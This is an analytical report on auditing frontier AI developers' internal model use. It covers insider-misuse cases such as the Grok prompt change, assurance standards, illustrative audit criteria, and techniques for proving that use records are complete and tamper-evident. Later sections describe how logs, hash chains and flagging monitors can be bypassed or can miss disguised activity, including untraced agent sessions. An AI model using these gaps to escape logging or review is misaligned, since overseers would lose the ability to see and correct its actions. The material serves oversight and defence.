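On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began replying to X users' unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every question. The change "circumvented" the company's code review process, according to the statement reproduced by VentureBeat. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that xAI did not say what had happened to those responsible.

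By xAI's account, the review did not operate for this change, but the fault may lie in the review's design. xAI promised new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, which suggests the software had previously let them. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025), so it had about three months to close the gap.

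A sample of completed reviews could not include a change that skipped review, so an auditor would have had to start from the changes that reached the live prompt to catch this one. Trying to publish an unapproved change in a test copy of the system would be quicker. xAI now describes itself as SOC 2 Type 2 compliant, but it isn't clear whether an auditor's report covered either May 2025 or the bot on X.

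A 2026 case at OpenAI involved the company's confidential information rather than its tools. OpenAI parted ways with two safety researchers and a programme manager who had allegedly shared sensitive details with an outside AI testing group, according to *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes all three as safety researchers. An internal security investigation concluded that they had mishandled the information, according to *OpenAI fires workers over mishandling sensitive data* (The News International, 2026).

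OpenAI had a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate, but both are for its business products. It isn't clear when the alleged sharing took place or which systems held the information, so the audits may not have covered it. If the three needed the information for their work, this was again legitimate access but improper use under OpenAI's rules. Outsiders might judge sharing with a safety group differently, but an auditor who tests a company's controls against its own policies would treat it as a breach.

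### What the auditors could have seen

| Case | People affected | How it came to light | Attestation in force | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, Abouammo | Several account holders | Unclear | FTC-ordered assessment by PwC | Legitimate access, improper use |
| Twitter, Alzabarah (alleged) | More than 6,000 | Unclear | The same, for most of the time | Improper use, or access rules too generous |
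| Twitter, 2020 | 130 accounts targeted | Twitter noticed on the day of the attack | FTC-ordered assessment by EY | Control too weak |
| Facebook | 87 million | Facebook knew by late 2015 | FTC-ordered assessments by PwC | Control too weak |
| Coinbase | 69,461 | Coinbase discovered the theft | Unclear | Legitimate access, improper use |
| xAI | Unknown | Grok's public replies | Unclear | Control not operating, perhaps through a design fault |
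| OpenAI (alleged) | Unknown | Internal investigation | SOC 2 and ISO 27001, for business products | Legitimate access, improper use, possibly out of scope |

The most common explanation in the table is that staff had legitimate access and used it improperly. Ordinary access testing is less able to detect this than any of the other explanations.

Gaps in scope don't fully explain the misuse at Twitter and Facebook, because the FTC's orders covered both companies' main services. Scope could matter a great deal at the AI developers, but too little information is public to say whether it does.

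The visible incidents were also discovered much faster than the quiet ones. The Twitter intruders and whoever changed Grok's prompt produced results that anyone could see within hours. Coinbase's support agents only copied records and, if the lawsuit is right, went unnoticed for months. A researcher quietly using an unreleased model for a forbidden purpose would be more like the Coinbase case.

### Whether certification reduces misuse

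Twitter's two clean opinions show that staff may be misusing a company's systems even when it receives a clean opinion. The assessments may still have prevented some misuse that never became public, since companies seldom announce that a control stopped a dishonest employee.

How much a clean opinion should reassure a reader depends on the problem the reader is worried about. Suppose 5 percent of companies have an employee who is misusing legitimate access, and auditors give a clean opinion to 90 percent of these companies and 95 percent of the others. A clean opinion then lowers the chance that a company has such an employee from 5 percent to 4.7 percent. Now suppose instead that 5 percent of companies have stopped reviewing access, and auditors give only 10 percent of these a clean opinion. A clean opinion then lowers the chance that a company has stopped its reviews from 5 percent to about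 0.6 percent. These figures are invented, but a clean opinion is probably weaker evidence that no employee is misusing access than that the company still reviews access.

A researcher would have to compare certified companies with similar uncertified ones to measure the effect of certification. Simply comparing incident counts between certified and uncertified companies could give the wrong answer, as another invented example shows. In that example, certification halves the risk for both large and small companies.

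| | Certified companies with an incident | Uncertified companies with an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 24 of 800 (3%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| Small | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| All | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |

The certified group has more incidents overall because it contains more large companies, which hold more data and attract more attackers. Better log review could also inflate the group's count, since a company that looks for misuse will find more of it.

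Other biases make certification look better than it is. Companies that already take security seriously may be more likely to pay for an audit. Comparing the same company before and after certification doesn't solve the problem, because some companies buy their first audit after a breach, and a better year tends to follow an unusually bad one, with or without an audit.

A researcher could better test whether certification affects incidents if a large customer required it only for contracts above a fixed value. Suppliers just above and just below that value should be otherwise similar, so a difference in their incidents would more likely be due to certification.

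Such a study would also need a lot of companies. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between incident rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If certification cut the yearly rate of all security incidents from 4 percent to 2 percent, a researcher would need about 1,140 companies in each group to detect the difference. Staff misuse is rarer, and if certification cut its rate from 0.4 percent to 0.2 percent, the study would need about 11,700 companies in each group, or fewer companies followed for several years. A finding of "no significant difference" in a study of a few hundred companies is therefore not evidence that certification doesn't work.

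## Writing criteria for an audit of internal model use records

Coinbase's bribed support agents needed their access for their jobs, so to catch misuse like theirs, a company has to examine what people did with their access. For an AI developer, this means examining its use records. A use record shows who used which model, when and by what route, and includes the input and output if the developer keeps them.

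*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) concludes that current external assurance largely omits the risks of using models internally before release. Anyone who wants an audit of these records must therefore decide what level of assurance to ask for and what type of report to buy, then find or write suitable criteria.

### How much assurance to ask for

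Under the AICPA's attestation standards, a developer can hire an accountant for an examination, a review or agreed-upon procedures. An examination gives reasonable assurance, as a SOC 2 report does. A review, which is unrelated to an access review, gives limited assurance, so the accountant gathers less evidence and gives a weaker conclusion. For agreed-upon procedures, the accountant performs specified tests and reports the findings without an opinion. The IAASB's international standard, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), also distinguishes reasonable from limited assurance, but does not count agreed-upon procedures as assurance.

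Suppose a developer says that it recorded every staff request to an unreleased model from January to June.

| Engagement | What the auditor might report | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | In the auditor's opinion, the statement is correct in all material respects | The auditor gathered enough evidence to make a seriously wrong opinion unlikely |
| Review | Nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong | A lighter check found no serious problem, but fuller testing might find one |
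| Agreed-upon procedures | The auditor sent 60 requests by five routes and found records of 57 | Three of those 60 requests left no record. The reader has to decide how much that matters |

A review seems a poor choice for use records. Under the review standard the AICPA proposed in February 2026, accountants would not have to obtain evidence that the information they use is accurate and complete, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*. They would have to do more than ask questions, but they would mainly make inquiries and analyse the information, for example by looking for odd trends in the figures.

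Suppose staff can reach the model by five routes and the company records only three of them. An accountant who compares the number of records from month to month would see a steady trend, because the other two routes are missing every month. The report could then truthfully say that nothing had come to the accountant's attention. (The new standards would apply only to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*.)

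Agreed-upon procedures make more sense for a first year. They would show the developer where its records have gaps before anyone has to decide how many gaps are acceptable. But the report would cover only what someone thought to ask about, so the auditor would have no reason to test a sixth route that nobody had listed.

An examination is the best choice for a reader who has to rely on the records. A developer that starts one and finds that half its records are missing can't then switch to a review, because the IAASB states that being unable to get enough evidence is not an acceptable reason to move to limited assurance. But a developer could ask for a review from the start, so readers have reason to ask why a company chose one.

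### Which kind of report

A SOC 2 report with added criteria, often called "SOC 2+", is probably the easiest to buy, because auditors and customers already know the format. The auditor tests the added criteria together with the usual trust services criteria. But SOC 2 objectives come from a company's commitments to customers, and few customer contracts cover what researchers do with an unreleased model. The developer could address this by publishing rules for staff use, because the AICPA accepts public statements as a source of commitments.

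A company can also add controls to an ISO certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance already runs a scheme in which certifiers assess a company against the Alliance's Cloud Controls Matrix as part of an ISO 27001 assessment, according to its *CSA STAR Resources*. The control objectives in ISO 42001, which might seem a more natural base, are only high-level. With either standard, readers would still get a certificate without test results.

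The third possibility is a separate examination report on use records alone. The developer could still borrow from the trust services criteria, which can apply to a single division, to "a particular type of information used by the entity", and to organisations that don't provide a service to others. Customers would be less likely to confuse a separate report with the report on the company's API, but it would be unfamiliar. If the criteria are made for a special purpose, the auditor also has to warn readers that the information may not suit other purposes.

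A separate report seems best for readers who aren't customers, provided the auditor includes a table of tests like the one in a Type 2 report. A developer whose main readers are customers could reasonably choose SOC 2+ and name its internal model platform as the system.

### What the AI Controls Matrix covers

The most obvious source of added criteria is the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which has 247 control objectives in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). By the Alliance's own comparison, ISO 42001 fully covers 145 of them, partly covers 97 and omits five.

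Several of the controls cover relevant subjects. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* lists the control titles from a slightly earlier version, including "User Access Review", "Uniquely Identifiable Users", "Safeguard Logs Integrity", "Input Monitoring", "Output Monitoring" and "AI Acceptable Use". Another control covers restricting agents' access.

Whether these controls cover a developer's own staff depends on how the auditor applies the Cloud Security Alliance's roles. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) defines a model provider as an organisation that develops, trains and distributes models. The introduction to the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* directs auditors to model governance, training data, secure development and the model's life cycle. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines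 for AI Customers (AIC)* defines an "AI customer" as one that uses AI services and is responsible for controlling the risks within its own organisation.

A developer whose researchers use its unreleased model is in both positions, and neither definition mentions this case. An auditor could sensibly treat the research division as a customer of the team that runs the model and apply both sets of guidelines. But a developer could also ask to be assessed only as a model provider, and readers might not notice that the other set had not been applied.

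The Cloud Security Alliance describes its *Guidelines for CPAs Providing CSA STAR or STAR for AI Attestation Program* (2026) as covering professional requirements, competence, ethics, the scope and criteria of SOC 2+ engagements, and how to submit a report to its public registry. That description doesn't mention staff use, so the guidelines don't seem to settle whether a report covers it, and a reader would need to check the scope of each one.

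More relevant controls may follow. The Alliance planned to turn catastrophic risk scenarios into auditable controls between June and September 2026, develop ways to validate them by December, and run pilot assessments in the first half of 2027. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) noted in May that the plan did not yet include the text of any control.

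### Why "staff use is appropriate" fails

An attestation can cover staff behaviour. PCAOB's *AT Section 101* lists behaviour as a possible subject and gives corporate governance and human resource practices as examples. Accountants have also reported on defence contractors' answers to a questionnaire about ethics and conduct. The difficulty is finding suitable criteria.

US accountants usually test criteria for relevance, objectivity, measurability and completeness. Relevant criteria help readers make their decisions, and complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably change those decisions. Criteria are objective if they are free from bias, and measurable if different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results. The international standard lists much the same qualities under slightly different names, and adds that readers must be able to understand the criteria. It also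 rules out "vague descriptions of expectations".

Two auditors could interpret the criterion "staff use of unreleased models is appropriate" differently. Suppose a researcher has an unreleased model search for security flaws in software that hospitals use, and says she was testing its abilities. One auditor might pass this because testing models is her job, while another might fail it because nobody approved the search and the model found real flaws.

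The criterion is relevant, but it isn't measurable, because the two auditors disagree about the same facts. It isn't objective if the developer decides afterwards what counts as appropriate. It is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify which models it covers or whether an agent's actions count as staff use.

The developer can replace it in two steps. First, it writes a policy that lists which uses are forbidden and which need approval. For example, staff might need written approval from the security team before searching for flaws in another organisation's software. Both auditors would then look for an approval dated before that night. Second, the developer adds a criterion that requires someone independent to compare staff use with the policy within a set time and record a decision.

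The drawback is that an auditor could now give a clean opinion because the company checked its staff properly, even if the checks found that several had broken the rules. The report should therefore give the number of breaches found. The policy also matters more, since a developer whose policy permits "any research purpose" could find no breaches at all. The IAASB requires criteria to be available to the intended readers, and the policy is arguably part of the criteria because it determines whether a session passes.

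### Eight illustrative criteria

The criteria below are illustrative and do not come from any standard. In them, a "covered model" is any unreleased model that took at least half as much computing power to train as the developer's most capable released model, or that beats the released model on a test named in advance. The term also includes any version derived from such a model, and any released model that staff can use with its safeguards switched off.

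1. **Routes.** The company lists every route by which a person or program can send a request to a covered model, including loading the weights directly, and updates the list within one working day of a change.
2. **Attribution.** Each use record identifies one named person. If an agent made the request, the record identifies both the agent and the person whose instruction started its work.
3. **Record fields.** Each record contains the time, user, route, model version, project, full input and full output.
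4. **Retention.** The company keeps each record for at least 18 months, and longer if it relates to an open investigation.
5. **Protection.** Nobody can alter or delete a record during that time. Pausing the recording takes two people who report to different executives, and leaves a record of its own.
6. **Independent review.** A reviewer outside the user's reporting line examines every flagged session within two working days, and at least 200 randomly chosen sessions a month. The reviewer compares each session with the use policy and records a decision with reasons.
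7. **Escalation.** The reviewer reports a suspected breach within 24 hours to a named person outside the research division. If a senior executive is involved, the report goes to a committee of the board.
8. **Model access.** Every quarter, the user's manager and the model's owner each confirm or reject the access of every person and agent. The company removes rejected access within two working days.

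The table tests each of them.

| Criterion | Relevance: why a reader would care | Objectivity: where bias could enter | Measurability: what the auditor can count | Completeness: what it misses on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes | Use by an unlisted route may leave no record | The company could call a route "experimental" and omit it | Working routes missing from the list | Copies of the weights outside the company |
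| Attribution | Nobody can follow up an anonymous request | Little room for bias | Records without exactly one named person | Someone using a colleague's login |
| Record fields | A reviewer can't judge a request they can't read | The company could exempt secret projects | Records with an empty field | A false project name |
| Retention | Misuse may come to light months later | The company could choose a short period | The age of the oldest record from each route | Requests that the company never recorded |
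| Protection | The people recorded may want to hide something | The company could leave out its most senior administrators | People who can alter a record or stop the recording alone | False records created at the source |
| Independent review | This criterion deals with what people used the model for | Reviewers work for the company and apply its policy | Late decisions, and decisions without reasons | Misuse that looks like ordinary work |
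| Escalation | A finding protects nobody if it goes no further | Reviewers could avoid calling anything "suspected" | Hours from decision to report | Breaches that the reviewer excused |
| Model access | Fewer users mean fewer chances of misuse | Managers may favour their own teams | Missed reviews and late removals | Misuse by people who need access |

Each criterion misses something, so completeness has to be judged across the whole set. The other seven criteria depend on the first, which requires a complete list of the ways requests reach the models. If 70 percent of requests go through a chat interface and 30 percent come from jobs on the computing cluster, a company that lists only the interface could meet the other seven almost perfectly while recording nothing about the jobs. The auditor would therefore test whether the list is complete before relying on any other result.

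The criteria also leave out theft of the weights and the quality of the use policy. To be complete, they would also have to cover the company's disclosures, where those matter to readers. They could reasonably require a developer to state how many covered models, routes and users it had, how many requests it exempted from recording, and how many breaches its reviewers found.

People are likely to argue most about which fields to record. HITRUST, an organisation that publishes security requirements, has an example test that covers most of the fields above, including the exact input and output. But a standard from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, calls for keeping full prompts and responses only after a security-relevant event, or with the user's explicit consent and a documented legal basis. This is in its logging chapter, titled *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*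 in a partly translated copy.

That restriction protects people's privacy and reduces the amount of sensitive text an intruder could steal. But if a company keeps the text only after an alert, it will have nothing to review when a researcher's misuse doesn't raise one. For the developer's own staff and its most capable models, it seems better to keep all the text in a sealed store and record who opens it and why. The developer would still need to check employment and privacy law in each country where it has staff. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a draft international standard, separates required from recommended fields for AI logs and provides for access by third parties. It could eventually serve as a source for this criterion that wasn't written by a developer.

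The numbers also need reasons. An auditor who covers January to December and finishes testing at the end of April needs records up to 16 months old, so keeping records for 18 months leaves a small margin. The sample of 200 random sessions is harder to justify. If reviewers find no breach in 200 sessions, they can be 90 percent confident only that the breach rate is below about 1.1 percent. With a million sessions a month, that could still mean more than 11,000 breaches a month. The company would have to rely on its flagging software to find one person committing breaches.

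### What management signs

In most examinations, management asserts in writing that the subject meets the criteria, and the auditor then tests that assertion. Here, the developer might assert that its controls over use records met all eight criteria from January to June, except that the output of jobs on one cluster went unrecorded until 9 March.

A specific assertion is valuable because someone has to find out whether it is true before signing it. Under the international standard, management needs its own reasonable basis for the assertion and can't rely on the auditor's report instead. The developer would therefore have to count its own routes and missing records before the auditor arrived. If the auditor later found a second cluster without records, readers would learn about the gap and that management either hadn't known about it or hadn't disclosed it.

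US accountants can also do a direct examination, in which they measure the subject themselves without management measuring it first. The AICPA introduced this option in 2020, and CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA's New Direct Examination Engagements Standard Uses a Practitioner's Expertise* (2020) suggests that it will help with new subjects. It could suit a developer that doesn't yet know how to measure its own records. But CPA Academy explains that the accountant does not need an assertion from the developer. No executive would therefore have to declare that the records are complete, so an examination with an assertion is generally preferable for readers of the audit report.

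### Who is competent to do the audit

An ordinary IT auditor could do much of this work, including familiar tasks such as checking retention periods or the dates of access reviews. Gomez and colleagues judge that traditional IT and security audit skills transfer well to access controls, logging and monitoring.

Two of the criteria need rarer skills. To test the list of routes, someone has to know how researchers load a model's weights onto a cluster and how one agent can start another. To check the reviewers' decisions, someone has to read a long session and recognise, for instance, that a series of harmless-looking coding questions is being used to build an attack tool.

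The accounting firm can hire experts for this, but the partner who signs the report keeps sole responsibility for the conclusion. IAASB requires the partner to know enough about the subject to accept that responsibility. The auditor must also assess the expert's competence and objectivity, and ask an outside expert about interests that could threaten that objectivity. Objectivity could be a problem, because many of the people who understand a leading developer's research systems have worked for one, and some may still own its shares. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and suggests that several organisations work together when no single auditor has all the skills.

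### Whether the company will write weak criteria

The most serious objection to this approach is that the audited company may write the criteria it is audited against. A developer could promise to keep use records for only seven days. That promise is precise and easy to measure, and the auditor could give a clean opinion on it every year.

A criterion that requires only seven days of records should fail the completeness test, since those records can't help anyone who learns of misuse a month later. But the auditor who has to say so works for the company that wrote the criterion. EY accepted the criteria that Twitter's management had developed for its FTC-ordered assessments, but EY's acceptance didn't show outsiders whether the criteria were demanding.

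The standards contain some protection. Under the international standard, specially written criteria are unsuitable if they lead to a misleading report. It is also "desirable" for the intended users or the party paying for the work to acknowledge that the criteria suit the users' purposes, though this is weak protection if the developer is paying. A stronger passage states that an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped select the criteria.

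Brundage and colleagues go further and argue that auditors should be able to define the criteria instead of checking the developer's preferred ones. This would draw on the auditors' expertise and stop the developer from choosing the criteria for its own audit. However, an auditor that depends on the developer's fees also has a reason to set easy criteria, and developers would be hard to compare if their auditors used different criteria.

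A professional body could solve both problems. Auditors can presume that criteria are suitable if a recognised body issued them after an open process and they meet readers' needs. The AICPA sought public comment on its trust services criteria and has written criteria for controls over stablecoins, a kind of digital currency, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Performing an attest engagement*. It could also write criteria for use records, though probably not quickly.

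Until then, the developer could draft the wording, since it knows its own systems best, and the people who will rely on the report could set the numbers. A government department, for example, might insist that the developer keep records for 18 months and remove access within two days. The developer would then publish the criteria and the use policy, and explain every later change.

Publishing the promises answers much of the objection. If one developer promises to keep its records for seven days and another for 18 months, anyone can see which promise is weaker without trusting either auditor. Nobody could make that comparison if both auditors had found staff use "appropriate".

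## Testing whether the use records are complete and unaltered

An auditor who samples only from the developer's use records can't find a session that nobody recorded. Even reading every record would not reveal sessions on a cluster that sends no records.

The FBI had this problem with its searches of foreign intelligence data. Section 702 of a US surveillance law lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, and FBI staff need approval to search these communications for information about an American. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), government lawyers checked only searches that the FBI itself had labelled as concerning Americans. They reviewed about 9,089 of these from one year and found that 98.6 percent followed the rules.

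Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* describes a filter tool that let agents pick out people who had been in contact with a foreign target. The FBI did not treat this as searching, so it did not count the uses and nobody audited them. The Justice Department learned of the tool in August 2024, but agents could still use it until early 2025. The department told the surveillance court that it lacked the historical data to check whether those searches had followed the rules. The article was written by campaigners for tighter limits, but this account relies on the government's own admissions. A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives a newer rate of 98.9 percent, again only for searches the FBI had identified.

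To find missing records, an auditor needs evidence from another source. Suppose an AI developer's records show that its staff, and agents acting for them, ran 2 million sessions on an unreleased model in June.

### Comparing the records with an independent total

In a reconciliation, the auditor compares recorded use with a total from another source, such as computing time or tokens processed. People who study how countries could check each other's AI projects call a version of this "compute accounting". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a data centre's operator adding up all the computing it has declared and comparing the sum with what its chips could have done. A small difference means the chips had little capacity left for undeclared work.

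The figures below are illustrative. The developer rents 5,000 chips to run the model, and June has 720 hours.

| Item | Chip-hours | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rented (5,000 × 720) | 3,600,000 | The cloud supplier's invoice |
| Idle or switched off | −540,000 | Electricity meters |
| Maintenance and other declared jobs | −160,000 | The cluster scheduler |
| Needed for the recorded sessions (1.3 trillion tokens, at 500,000 tokens per chip-hour) | −2,600,000 | The use records, and a speed test that the auditor watched |
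| Unexplained | 300,000 | |

Some of this difference probably has an innocent explanation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a job declared at 10^25 operations might take 1.5 × 10^25. Staff sessions can also use more computing than the records suggest, for example when a request crashes and runs again. If the crash reports account for 210,000 chip-hours, 90,000 remain unexplained, equivalent to 125 chips running all month. At the average session length, that would be enough for about 69,000 unrecorded sessions.

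But the auditor should not report 69,000 missing sessions, because the whole gap disappears if the model's true speed was 483,000 tokens per chip-hour instead of 500,000. The auditor should break the gap down by cluster and by day. A gap spread evenly over the month suggests that the speed figure is wrong, while a gap on one cluster over four nights suggests missing records.

Reconciliation also can't detect small amounts of use. A session 100 times longer than average would take 130 chip-hours, less than 0.005 percent of the month's total. The method can reveal that use through a busy route to the model isn't being recorded, but it would miss an evening of unrecorded use by one researcher.

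Comparing token counts is more exact, because the software that runs the model can count every token it processes, and that count should match the use records almost perfectly. But the same engineers may run both this software and the system that keeps the use records, and the count leaves out any copy of the model running elsewhere. An auditor should use both comparisons, and should get the list of chips from invoices and purchase records, not from the research team.

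The *Metering and Billing Direction* (2021) from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, requires larger phone companies to have an approved outside body check their billing systems. The allowed error in counting calls and other usage is 0.004 percent, or 1 in 25,000. At that rate, a developer could lose 80 of its 2 million sessions. Ofcom's rules against under-recording are mandatory for wholesale services but voluntary for retail ones. Phone companies have their own reason to look for missing call records, because they lose money on them. An AI developer loses no money when a staff session goes unrecorded, so it probably needs a mandatory rule more.

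The total also has to come from a source independent of the company. The phone company O2 overcharged 93,259 customers by about £960,000 in all while an approval body was auditing its billing, according to Commsrisk, a trade site. Commsrisk complained that the approval body had no independent data to compare with what O2 told it.

Electricity meters could eventually supply some of that data. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single AI chip and tried to tell declared work from hidden training. The method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training. It has been tried on only one chip and a very small model, and it can't identify who was using the chip. It could still help an auditor check that chips declared idle were in fact idle.

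### Running sessions and looking for them

The auditor can also use the model and then check whether the records show it. In these seeded sessions, the auditor uses ordinary staff accounts to send requests at unannounced times by each route on the developer's list. The auditor notes the time, account, route and exact text of each request, keeps the notes outside the company, and later asks for the records. Someone senior has to approve the sessions in advance, since a stranger using an unreleased model would look like an intruder, but the team that runs the recording should not know about them.

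If the auditor runs 60 sessions and finds all 60 in the records, the sampling formula used earlier for access controls gives 95 percent confidence that at most 4.9 percent of comparable sessions are missing. Up to about 97,000 of the 2 million sessions could therefore still be missing.

The auditor can go beyond 60 because software can run a seeded session and check its record automatically, while a person takes several minutes to read an access request. If the auditor runs 299 seeded sessions and finds them all in the records, the bound falls to 1 percent, and with about 3,000 it falls to 0.1 percent.

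The bound applies only to sessions like the auditor's own, made by the same routes, from the same kinds of account and in the same weeks. It doesn't cover routes missing from the developer's list, people who can pause the recording, or people trying to avoid leaving a record, which the auditor was not doing. If the 60 sessions were split evenly between five routes, finding records of all 12 sessions on one route shows only that at most 22 percent of that route's sessions are missing from the records. An auditor who wants the 4.9 percent bound for each route needs 60 sessions on each.

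Kimpson's experiment shows that such tests can expose one fault in a monitor and miss another. When Kimpson fed the monitor known examples of training, the working version flagged all of them and a badly set-up version flagged 0.17 percent. But a monitor with a different fault still flagged more than 99 percent of the plain examples while completely missing one kind of disguised training.

If a seeded session is missing, the auditor should look for the cause before calculating a rate. Three missing sessions from one route on one night may mean that a server was down, in which case the developer can work out how long the fault lasted. Three scattered over the month with no explanation are more worrying. The auditor should also compare each record's fields with the seeded session, because a record with the wrong user or half the text is a failure too.

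### Protecting records after they are made

A record that was complete in June may not be complete when the auditor arrives in September. Developers can combine three protections against this.

The simplest safeguard is storage that accepts new records but prevents old ones from being changed or deleted until a set period ends. This stops most people, but it may not stop whoever controls the storage system.

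The second protection uses hashes. A hash is a short string that software computes from a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data gives a different hash. In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it. If someone edits record 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 501. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 agent actions. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last record because no later record stored that record's hash.

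An administrator with enough control can also alter records undetected by rewriting everything from a chosen record onwards and recomputing the hashes. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening tool for biological designs, warns that the tool's own log has this weakness. It adds that someone can delete the latest records without leaving a trace, because the shorter chain is still valid.

The developer can prevent this by sending a digest and a count of the records outside the company every day. The digest is a single hash that depends on every record so far. If an administrator deletes a Tuesday record on Thursday and recomputes the chain, the result no longer matches Tuesday night's digest. Outside digests also stop a developer from showing different versions of its records to different readers. Bindschaedler and colleagues could not detect this deception at all without an outside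 digest.

| Protection | What it proves | Who could still get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage that only accepts additions | Ordinary users and administrators have not changed or deleted stored records | Whoever controls the storage system |
| Chained hashes | Nobody has changed, removed or reordered a record without recomputing everything after it | Someone who can recompute the chain, or who removes the latest records |
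| Daily digests lodged outside | The records up to that time are the same as when the developer lodged the digest | Someone who changes a record before that day's digest |

These protections add little delay and cost little. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, the full system added about 48 microseconds to each action, and publishing digests for 100,000 actions on a low-cost public blockchain would have cost about $2.30. A developer could also send its digests directly to the auditor, since they reveal nothing about what anyone typed. To test the system, the auditor recomputes the digest for every day in the period, compares it with the outside copy, and checks that no day is missing.

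None of this proves that a record was true when the system made it. If a researcher used a colleague's login, all three protections will preserve the wrong name. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their system does not guarantee that every action reaches the recorder. They also warn that nobody can trust records written after an intruder has taken over the machine that makes them. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers, and an auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They judge the top two levels to be not yet feasible.

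### Looking for improper sessions

Suppose the records are complete and unaltered, and 20 of the 2 million sessions broke the developer's rules. A random sample of 60 sessions would have about a 0.06 percent chance of including at least one of them. For a 95 percent chance of including one, the auditor would have to read about 278,000 sessions, or 14 percent of the total. At ten minutes each, that is about 26 years of work for one person.

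The Justice Department's lawyers had an easier version of this task because the error they were looking for was fairly common. They read 10,667 searches that the FBI had labelled as not concerning Americans and found 64 with the wrong label. A sample of the same size from the developer's sessions would have only about a 10 percent chance of including any of the 20.

The auditor therefore has to test the developer's review process. Under the illustrative criteria, independent reviewers examine every flagged session and some chosen at random. The auditor can check whether they did so on time, and read some of the sessions to see whether the reviewers' decisions make sense.

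A review process can pass these tests and still miss misuse. If the flagging software catches 90 percent of improper sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, in June it would flag about 2,000 innocent sessions and 18 of the 20 improper ones, so the reviewers would never see the other two. Three reviewers could read all the flagged sessions, but fewer than 1 in 100 would be improper, and people who nearly always find nothing tend to stop looking carefully. If they wrongly dismissed three of the 18, an auditor who re-read 60 dismissed sessions would have about a 9 percent chance of picking at least one of the three. Planting forbidden sessions, as in the earlier test of monitoring tools, is a better way to check the reviewers.

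So the auditor could conclude that the review process worked as the developer described it, although that isn't evidence that nobody misused the model. A working process is still useful because it gives staff a reason to expect that someone might review what they do.

### Tracing an agent's session to a person

Many of the 2 million sessions would probably come from agents. An engineer might give an agent a task on Monday, the agent might start a dozen others, and one of those might send a request at 3 a.m. on Wednesday. The record of that request may list only the agent that sent it.

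An action can be traced only if its record links to whatever started it. Bindschaedler and colleagues include in each record the identity of the requesting agent, a pointer to the earlier record and the limits of the authority passed on. They also recommend a cryptographic signature for human approvals, since anyone who can write to the log could type in an approver's name. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites guidance that a system should create the record when the action happens, not reconstruct it after the task ends. Otherwise, an agent that crashes halfway through may leave no record.

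The earlier test, which traces an agent's actions back to a person, can't reveal agents whose sessions are missing from the records. The auditor should therefore also trace several engineers' instructions forward. This requires a separate list of the agents that ran, such as the list of temporary credentials the company issued.

The record of a scheduled job can be accurate and still not identify anyone who is answerable for the session. For example, a job that runs every night may be traced to an engineer who set it up a year ago and has since left. The developer should give each job a current owner and stop the job when that owner leaves.

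Even a perfect trace doesn't show what the engineer intended, since the agent may have gone beyond a harmless request. The auditor can only establish that the developer knows whom to ask and has kept the instruction so that a reviewer can compare it with what the agent did.

### Keeping the content confidential

Use records contain much that a developer and its staff would reasonably want to keep private. A researcher may paste in the design of the next model or ask about a personal medical problem. Gomez and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which access to technical information, such as logs, improves an audit but increases the risk of a leak.

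Most of the tests above don't require the auditor to read what staff wrote, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. Reconciliation uses only counts, the digests are hashes, and the auditor writes the text of the seeded sessions. The auditor needs to read real sessions only to test the review process and to check some of the agent traces.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each record with its own key. An auditor investigating three records out of a thousand gets three keys, and can use the hashes to check that the text is what the system originally stored. The auditor must choose the three, or the developer could hand over only harmless ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive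 to share. Summaries would protect secrets well, but the auditor would have to test them, especially if the developer's own model wrote them.

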